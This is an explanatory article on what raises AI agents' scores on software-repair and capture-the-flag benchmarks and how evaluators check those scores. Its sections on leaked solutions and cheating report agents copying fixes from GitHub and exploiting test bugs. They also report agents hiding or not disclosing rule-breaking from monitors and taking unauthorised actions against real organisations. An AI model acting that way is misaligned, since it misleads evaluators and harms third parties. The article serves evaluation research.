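# What raises the scores of AI agents on software and security benchmarks, and how to find out

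## What an agent's benchmark score consists of, and how far scores have risen

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose the next command, over many steps and without human help. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent solves. Much of this testing covers software repair, where the agent must fix a reported fault in an existing program, and computer security, where it attempts capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). CTFs are puzzles from competitions between human teams, and the solver must exploit a weakness in a system to obtain a hidden string, the flag. Some require reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does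 without its source code.

In 2023, the best language model solved about one in fifty of the repair tasks in the leading benchmark. By late 2026, the best agents solved nearly all the tasks in its successor, and scores on security tasks had also risen steeply. Models may have learned to write better code, reason better, or handle tools. They may also have had more computing time, better software around them, or a more lenient grader. All of these affect the score, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

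### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, also called a harness or framework. The model produces only text, and the scaffold is the software that does everything else. It sends the model its instructions, keeps a record of the run, calls the model in a loop and determines when to stop. It also provides tools the model can call, such as a shell for typing commands, a file editor, or a decompiler that turns a compiled program back into something like source code.

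Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes whenever an event has no end date. The scaffold gives the model the report and the location of the code. The model replies with a sentence or two of reasoning and a command that searches the code for "end_date". The scaffold runs the search and adds the resulting list of six files to the text the model reads next. The model opens one file, then writes a short script to reproduce the crash. The scaffold runs the script and returns an error message with a line number. The model edits that line, runs the script again, sees no error and submits its change. The full log of the attempt, including the instructions, model text, commands and outputs, is called the transcript, or trajectory.

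*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level CTF tasks, describes the same loop formally. At step *t* the model reads a memory *m<sub>t</sub>* and produces a response *r<sub>t</sub>*, which contains an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The scaffold executes the action, which takes the environment from state *s<sub>t−1</sub>* to *s<sub>t</sub>* and yields an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. The scaffold then builds the next memory, *m<sub>t+1</sub>*, from the old memory, the response and the observation. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a maximum number of steps. In the paper's own agent, the memory held only the initial prompt and the last three responses and observations, so the model lost anything it had read four steps earlier unless it had copied it into its own text. Even a very capable model could fail a long task for that reason alone.

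### How a repair task and a CTF task get their grade

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for software-repair benchmarks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 popular open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the ones that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and kept the pull request as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

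The model receives the text of the issue and the repository, which is all the project's code as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. The tests that used to fail must now pass, which shows that the fault is gone, and the ones that already passed (a median of 51 per task) must still pass, which shows that the patch broke nothing else. The grader does not compare the patch with the human programmer's, so a different repair counts equally. The model has far more code to search than to change. The average repository has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touched about 33 of them.

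*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a later set, as a subset of 500 tasks that people selected for clear problem statements and reliable tests. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), software engineers reviewed the tasks by hand and filtered out vague issues and tests so strict that they would reject correct fixes. The successor, SWE-Bench Pro, includes tasks in Go and JavaScript or TypeScript as well as Python. Its tasks tend to require fixes that span several files, and each issue comes with an added written specification.

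A CTF task has a simpler grader. One Cybench task, from the HKCert competition, gives the agent a copy of a website's source code and the website itself, which requires a one-time password at login. One file in the copy reveals the username and password (both are "admin"), and another has a type-checking bug that lets an attacker skip the one-time password. The real flag is on the running server, and the copy contains a dummy flag. The agent scores 1 if it submits the real flag or if that flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise.

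That grade is hard to earn by accident, but it is coarse. Zhang and colleagues therefore broke their tasks into subtasks, each a question with its own answer. In one run on the login task with these questions as guidance, GPT-4o misidentified the file containing the bypass bug but still captured the flag, so a success doesn't show that an agent has every skill the task seems to require.

### Scores measured in human time

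A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks happen to be, and it stops being informative once it nears 100%. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, devised a measure that can keep rising, so long as someone can supply harder tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time that skilled humans need for it, which an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who introduced it, had professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks ranged from one second of human work to 30 hours. A multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script counts as three seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading simulator as eight hours. They then fitted, for each agent, the curve

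p(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = ½), β sets how sharply success falls off with length, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. The horizon at 80% success comes out four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%.

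METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates, explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. People often misread it as the time for which an agent can work unattended, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks as long as its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original scale. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved roughly a third every time and failed another third every time.

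### What goes into one score

An agent's benchmark score depends on nine things, and a change in any of them could raise it: the model, the scaffold, the tools, the prompts, the reasoning setting (how much the model writes to itself before it acts), the token budget (how many word fragments it may read and write in one attempt), the number of attempts, the task set and the grader.

An agent's benchmark score depends partly on its model, which can change without changing its name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must complete a chain of 32 attack steps. The chain would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's model finished the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is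 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

The same figures show why the number of attempts matters. An evaluator who averages over attempts would report 30% for the April version, while one who uses pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, would report the range as solved. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so an agent that solves a task one time in five has about a 67% chance of solving it at pass@5. Averaging over more runs, as METR does with six per task, makes the estimate more stable but does not tend to raise it.

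AISI caps the token budget for its standard security runs at 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models face the same limit. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The scaffold determines what the model sees, which can greatly affect its score. In the original SWE-bench tests, Claude 2 scored 1.96% without an agent loop. A keyword-search program picked files from the repository, and the model had to write its patch from those in one attempt. At one of the settings tested, the search found none of the files that the human fix had changed in almost half the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the right files, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. When they also hid most of the irrelevant lines in those files, it solved 5.9%, three times its original score. No real scaffold could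 do this, because it requires knowing the answer. Using a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, with the ordinary keyword search only about doubled the original score, to 3.79%.

Developers tune an agent's model, reasoning setting, tools and prompts to one another, so these tend to change together. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports each result for a "system", meaning a model, its effort setting and its scaffold. Kimi K3 at "max" effort resolves 97.5% of tasks in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single shell tool. GPT-6 Astra at "high" effort resolves 96.9% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The margins of error overlap, and even if they did not, the comparison would not show which model is better, because the two systems differ in all three parts.

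Changes to the task set can matter just as much. In January 2026 METR revised its suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It then measured several older models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The ratio between the two horizons therefore rose from about 26 to about 61. METR attributes most of the shift to the task changes and random variation between runs, and a small share to the new software it used to run the tests.

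The last component of a score is the grader. METR's (2026) predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### The rise to be explained

The table sets early results beside late ones, with the changes other than the model that came between them.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | What else changed | Source |
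|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2, October 2023) | Saturated by 2026 | 2,294 tasks, then the 500 of Verified; a single patch, then agents | Jimenez and colleagues; Dan and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | None on this version | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, 2026) | 642 tasks, down from 731 in version 1, many of them repaired | Dan and colleagues |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023 version) | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | Scaffolds differ between some models; same 228-task suite | METR |
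| AISI's CTF suite | Apprentice tasks under 9% (late 2023); no expert task solved before April 2025 | Apprentice tasks 50% (2025); expert tasks 73% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Expert runs in 2026 went up to 50 million tokens | AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*; AISI |

The SWE-bench row has the widest gap but is the weakest evidence about models, because the tasks became cleaner between the two scores and the model gained the ability to explore the repository, run code and correct itself. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the gap is due to the model. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best systems have almost no room left to improve, though scores on a harder subset of 51 tasks still range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

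The values in METR's row come from comparable tasks, but they have wide margins of error (170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5) and date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates. Later models have reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a press report. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

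AISI's figures should be read alongside the test settings. The 73% on expert tasks comes from runs with a budget twenty times the standard cap, while a comparison published in July 2026 used the standard cap, with 70 tasks and five attempts at each. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend.

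None of these scores comes from the newest models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026, but the launch graphs listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* include none of the four measures in the table. METR's update from that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve. The years when scores were moving through the middle of the scale are more useful than the present for finding what raises them, because no component can improve results on tasks that every agent already solves.

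### Three ingredients in one run

People usually attribute the rise to tool use, code generation or reasoning. Tool use means picking a suitable tool, calling it correctly and interpreting its output. Code generation means writing a program or patch that does what it should. Reasoning covers the steps in between, such as guessing where a fault lies, drawing conclusions from an error message and giving up on an idea that has failed. Kwa and colleagues list reasoning and tool use among the drivers of the trend they report, along with reliability and adapting to mistakes.

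The calendar repair needed all of them, often at the same time. When the model wrote a script to reproduce the crash, it was writing code, but it was also using a tool, since the script was of no use until the scaffold ran it. Deciding to reproduce the crash before changing anything took reasoning. In a scaffold whose only tool is a shell, every tool call is a line of code. The Cybench agent's responses put a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought and a command into one block of text. Such a run can't be divided into parts that each use only one ability.

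It is also hard to divide a rise in score among improvements that interact. AISI thinks better reasoning and more sophisticated scaffolds probably do interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. For example, suppose an old agent finds the fault in half of its tasks and writes a correct fix for half of the faults it finds, so it scores 25%. A new agent always does both and scores 100%, a rise of 75 points. Giving the old agent either the better fault-finding or the better code-writing alone raises its score to 50%, a gain of 25 points. The two gains add up to 50 points, which leaves 25 points of the rise not attributed to either improvement. Ablation instead starts from the new agent and removes one improvement at a time. Each removal lowers the score by 50 points, so the two losses add up to 100 points, more than the whole rise.

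## Checking that a higher score means more ability

Before anyone can divide a rise in scores among its causes, they need to know that the agent has become more able. A higher score can also come from luck, from a repaired grader, from solutions that the agent could look up during the test, from solutions that the model had already met in training, or from cheating. It makes sense to check them in that order, since luck needs only arithmetic while cheating may require someone to read thousands of transcripts. (Scores can also be too low, for example when a model refuses security tasks that it could have solved.)

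### Chance

Suppose an agent solves 350 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a pass rate of 70%. If the tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the measured rate will differ somewhat from the rate over the whole pool. The standard error gives the typical size of that difference:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, here from 66% to 74%. Tasks from the same software project tend to resemble one another, so the true error is probably somewhat larger.

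The difference between two agents' scores is subject to the error in both. If each scores around 70%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.05, or 2.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if the gap is nearly 6 points or more. Improvements from one model to the next are often smaller than that. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score on the benchmark rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The standard error of that difference is 2.6 points, so the gain is only slightly larger than the roughly 5 points needed to make chance an unlikely explanation. The best of many published scores is also likely to have benefited from luck.

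Fortunately, the two agents usually attempt the same tasks, which allows a much sharper test. Most tasks are either so easy that both agents solve them or so hard that neither does, and these reveal nothing about which agent is better. Only the tasks on which they differ matter. If the new agent alone solves *b* tasks and the old agent alone solves *c*, the difference in pass rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

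SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

Say the old agent solves 350 of 500 tasks and the new one 365, with 30 tasks that only the new agent solves and 15 that only the old one does. If we treat the scores as two separate samples, the new agent's 3-point lead has a 95% interval from −2.6 to 8.6 points, so the new agent could well be worse. The paired formula gives 0.4 to 5.6. If the agents were equally good, each of the 45 tasks that only one of them solved would be as likely to be solved by the old agent as by the new one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 4% of the time. Dan and colleagues used a paired test to detect a gap of 1.7 points between two scaffolds on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, because one solved 17 tasks that the other missed and missed only 6 that the other solved. A paired test requires each agent's result on every task, which is a good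 reason for evaluators to publish more than the totals.

The simple formula for the standard error fails when scores are near 100%. It would give an agent that solved every task a standard error of zero, even though the agent might fail on other tasks. Dan and colleagues therefore use the Wilson interval, which contains all the true success rates under which the observed score would be unsurprising. Claude Opus 5 failed 4 of the 642 tasks, and its interval runs from 98.4% to 99.8%. Scores on small task sets need even more caution. The benchmark's Hard split has 51 tasks, so each is worth about 2 points, and the gap between Opus 5 at 98.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 92.2% is only three tasks.

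The same agent can also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In their scaffold experiment, Dan and colleagues found that 65% of the variation in success remained after accounting for the task, the model and the scaffold, and they attribute it to variation between runs. Repeating each task reduces this part of the error, but only adding more tasks reduces the risk that the tasks happen to suit one agent.

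### Faults in the grading

Grading faults usually show up as tasks that strong agents keep failing with patches that look right. OpenAI investigated 138 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), even though three experts had checked every task before the benchmark's release.

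In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. One task asks for a diagram tool to use type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One such task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one.

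The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that knows only the description and the code should find it very hard to score far above 84%. But OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most of the tests that are too lenient. Those tests raise scores by letting wrong fixes pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew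 its recommendation. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Some faults lower scores and others raise them, so nobody can tell whether the total is too high or too low without repairing the tasks.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues fixed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89.

| Fault | Effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
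|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in the grader or environment | Correct fixes fail | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instruction | Correct fixes fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct fixes fail | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Incomplete fixes pass | 1 | 33 |
| Other | No clear effect | 15 | 6 |

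The total of 480 doesn't mean that two thirds of the old grades were wrong. The last round of audits flagged 200 tasks, close to OpenAI's count. On 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for instance to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole suite.

Such repairs can raise a score without any change in the model or its patches. In one task, any correct patch also has to update a sample settings file. The old grader then failed to apply its own edit to the same file and marked the patch as wrong. This kind of clash caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail on version 1, and none under the repaired grader.

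Repairing an instruction has a different effect, because it changes what the agent builds. In one task, agents write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires the folder name without its ending ("Sample"), but the instruction led agents to keep the full name ("Sample.app"). No agent had solved this task before the instruction specified removing the ending, and all five systems solved it afterward. To check that such repairs were sufficient without giving the answer away, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve each repaired task from the new text alone.

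After a repair, evaluators should run the old agent again on the new version, or at least compare the two agents only on tasks that nobody has changed. Testing the grader with submissions of known quality also helps. On the finished V2 set, the reference fix passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this check. In its benchmark, which tests data retrieval rather than programming, a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, against 97.5 for two frontier models. The scaffold made all the difficult decisions, and the grader checked the form of the answer rather than its content, so a set of invented records earned the same score as the correct ones.

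### Solutions within reach during the test

Tasks taken from public software projects have public solutions. An agent with internet access can find the accepted fix on the project's website, and sometimes an agent can find it offline. Dan and colleagues note that SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro included tasks whose project history still contained the later fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from that history.

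Leaks show up in transcripts as visits to code-hosting sites, and in patches that match the published fix word for word. Their effect on the score is much harder to measure, because an agent may copy a fix that it could have written itself. While preparing V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds. Removing all 351 from its score would have lowered it by 48 points, whereas blocking GitHub lowered it by 114 tasks, or about 16 points.

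Hyrax (2026), a company blog, gives figures of similar size, reported secondhand from an audit by the coding-tool maker Cursor. By that account, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, and its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% after Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access. Retrieved fixes would then account for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points without that access.

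Some of the 114 lost successes may be due to chance, since an agent can fail a task it passed before even if nothing has changed. Counting the changes in both directions helps test this. Dan and colleagues report such counts for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another team's repair of the benchmark. With leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If blocking had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal. By the paired formula, the net loss of 171 tasks is more than ten standard errors from zero.

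Cutting off the internet solves most of the problem. In V2, the agent can reach only the server that runs the model, and the project history no longer contains the fix. This matters even for the strongest systems. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. But programmers also use the internet legitimately, for example to download a missing component, so scores may fall partly because the agent can no longer solve some tasks by legitimate means. Comparing the fall on tasks where the agent had copied with the fall on tasks where it hadn't would separate this effect from the loss of copying.

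### Contamination

Blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from using solutions it learned in training. This contamination doesn't appear in the transcript as a website visit, so researchers have to test for it indirectly, usually by checking whether the model can supply details that weren't in the task.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of a bug report and the name of the project, but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model, o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They report that no model did better than 53% on tasks from equally popular projects outside the benchmark. The gap remained when they left out bug reports that mention the file.

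They also deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the bug report and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the output also appeared in the real fix. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on other tasks from the original SWE-bench. On more recent issues from the same projects, its overlap was only 18.2%, about the same as on an unrelated benchmark. General familiarity with the projects can't easily explain that drop, since the projects are the same.

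OpenAI found even clearer cases by having GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the real fix or details of the task text for some tasks. OpenAI gives examples rather than a rate, so these show that contamination exists but not how much of the score depends on it. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Success on a task that can't reasonably be solved from its description is good evidence of recall. In one of the 31, the hidden tests needed an option called `edit_only`, which the description never asks for, and GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that the project had added this option in about version 4.1.

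Naming the right file from memory isn't necessarily cheating, since a programmer who has worked on a project for years would also know which file handles logins. Naming the file is also not the same as fixing it, and an agent can find it by searching the code anyway. In Liang and colleagues' results, o3-mini named the right file in 68% of the Verified tasks, but only 3.6% of its rewritten code matched the real fix, so a model can remember which file to change without being able to reproduce the fix from memory. Evaluators need to know how far the score would fall if the model had never seen the project.

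Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, reordered and rewrote code near the fault without changing what it does, and renamed the project's files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names, and the tests stayed the same. The full disguise lowered the pass rate of all four models: from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and from 56.7% to 42.3% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which they ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. Renaming accounted for most of the fall, while rewording the bug reports made almost no difference by itself.

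Misleading names could slow down any model, even one that had never seen the project. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's pass rate stayed at 17.27%. However, that is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter, and chance could hide a similar reduction here, which would be four or five tasks. The number of actions per task is better evidence. The disguise raised it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, which suggests that most of the extra searching came from the loss of familiar names.

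Contamination can also create a false trend, because newer models may have seen more of the benchmark. When Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before a fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced part of the fix exactly in 12.1% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. But the GPT models they tested stayed between 17% and 18%. The drop of 6 to 14 points when tasks were disguised is also small compared with the rise in scores from 2% to over 70%. Contamination probably explains part of the late gains on SWE-bench Verified but little of the early ones. The best protection when comparing models is to use tasks that were written after all of them finished training or that have never been public. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't meet either condition, although OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model that could reproduce a complete fix.

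The evidence for CTFs is much thinner, since all these experiments used software projects. Memorization is clearly a risk, because human competitors often publish explanations of how they solved the puzzles. Evaluators can easily replace the flag so that a model can't succeed by remembering the string, but this doesn't help if the model remembers the method. A better test would follow Chen and colleagues and change a puzzle's names, numbers and layout while keeping the weakness the same, then compare the results with those on new puzzles of similar difficulty. Until someone does this, a high score on old competition tasks is weaker evidence of skill than the same score on private ones.

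### Cheating

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
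|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and the 237 successes that remained when GitHub was blocked show that this assumption is often wrong. Leaving the attempts out gave METR no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most for fitting the curve, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It believes that the model is not far beyond its rivals, but bases this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared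 and on the general trend.

Cheating can also give equally capable models different scores. The model that cheats more often will score higher if the grader misses the cheating and lower if the grader penalises it. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could change the score just by stating the rules more clearly.

Security tests have the same problem. AISI counts actions outside the scope of a task as cheating, and every model it has tested for this behaviour tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. The agent had to capture a flag in these tasks, and capturing it doesn't show whether the agent used a permitted route.

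AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, models that were asked afterwards described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI currently detects cheating through human review and monitoring by other models, but CyberScoop reports that AISI warned this may not always be enough, because future models may hide their actions better. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has tested the detector, for example on transcripts known to contain violations.

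Closing the shortcut and rerunning the task is more informative than adjusting the old score, because the new run shows what the agent can do by permitted means. Dan and colleagues also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result. Where a new run is impossible, evaluators can follow METR and publish the score under each way of counting the runs in which the agent cheated. If the new agent is ahead under all of them, the rise doesn't depend on the cheating, but if the agents' order changes, the scores can't be used to claim that the new agent is more able.

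Faulty tasks can encourage cheating. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in some runs an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, but that this is not the whole explanation, since some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed. It is now introducing stricter network limits, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

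## Separating the model from the scaffold

A rise in score that passes these checks shows that the agent has become more capable, but not whether the model or the scaffold caused the improvement, since developers often change both at once. To find out how much each change contributed, someone has to test the new model in the old scaffold and the old model in the new one.

### A crossed comparison, worked through

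In a crossed comparison, an evaluator runs every model in every scaffold, so two models and two scaffolds require four sets of runs. The evaluator uses the same tasks, token budget, number of attempts and grader in every set.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found four such sets on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. They collected 9,374 transcripts from 19 agents, which between them use 14 models and 8 scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Claude 4 Sonnet, with these pass rates:

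| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 33.6% | 66.6% | 33.0 points |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 70.4% | 17.4 points |
| Gain from OpenHands | 19.4 points | 3.8 points | |

Suppose a developer moved from the top left cell to the bottom right one and announced a rise of 36.8 points. The scaffold's share of that rise depends on which change is made first. If the scaffold is changed first, it adds 19.4 points (53% of the rise) and the model then adds 17.4. If the model is changed first, it adds 33.0 points and the scaffold then adds only 3.8 (10%).

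The two answers differ because the components interact. The interaction is the amount by which the full rise differs from the sum of the two separate gains:

70.4 − 66.6 − 53.0 + 33.6 = −15.6 points.

Starting from the old agent, the two changes add 19.4 and 33.0 points when made separately. These gains sum to 52.4, but making both changes adds only 36.8. A negative interaction like this means that the improvements overlap. For some tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in SWE-agent, either a better scaffold or a better model was enough, so the second improvement added nothing. In the invented example of fault-finding and code-writing, the interaction was positive because each improvement added more once the other had been made.

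Which order to use depends on the question. The 19.4 points are how much the better scaffold would have helped users of the old model, while the 3.8 points matter to someone deciding whether to switch scaffolds today. To divide the rise only one way, the usual solution is to average the two orders, which gives 25.2 points to the model and 11.6 to the scaffold. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, so an honest report gives the interaction alongside the averages. The number of sets of runs doubles with each added component. Three components need eight sets and have six possible orders, and ten components need 1,024 sets.

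The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the four scores as separate samples of 500 tasks, the interaction has a standard error of about 4.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from −24 to −7 points.

A bigger problem is that nobody planned this comparison. Different teams submitted the runs at different times, and each agent attempted each task only once. A scaffold may have changed between its run with the old model and its run with the new one. The study also lists both runs under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic released two versions of that model in 2024, in June and in October. If SWE-agent ran the first version and OpenHands the second, some of the 19.4 points come from the model. An evaluator who plans a crossed comparison can avoid these version differences by fixing the exact version of each model and scaffold before the first run.

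### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the gap between scaffolds shrank over three generations of Claude, from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then to 0.9. They conclude that the scaffold matters less as models improve, and that at the frontier a better model will improve results more than a redesigned scaffold.

Part of any such shrinkage could come from measuring gains in percentage points. An agent at 33.6% has 66 points left to gain, while one at 78.3% has only 22, so the same scaffold improvement may add fewer points. Log-odds reduce this problem because they have no upper limit. They are the logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moving to OpenHands raised the odds from 0.51 to 1.13, a factor of 2.23. The same factor would have taken Claude 4 Sonnet from 66.6% to 81.6%, but it reached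 only 70.4%, a factor of 1.19. For the third model, Claude Opus 4.5, the factor is 1.06. The gaps in log-odds are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.05, so they still shrink on this scale.

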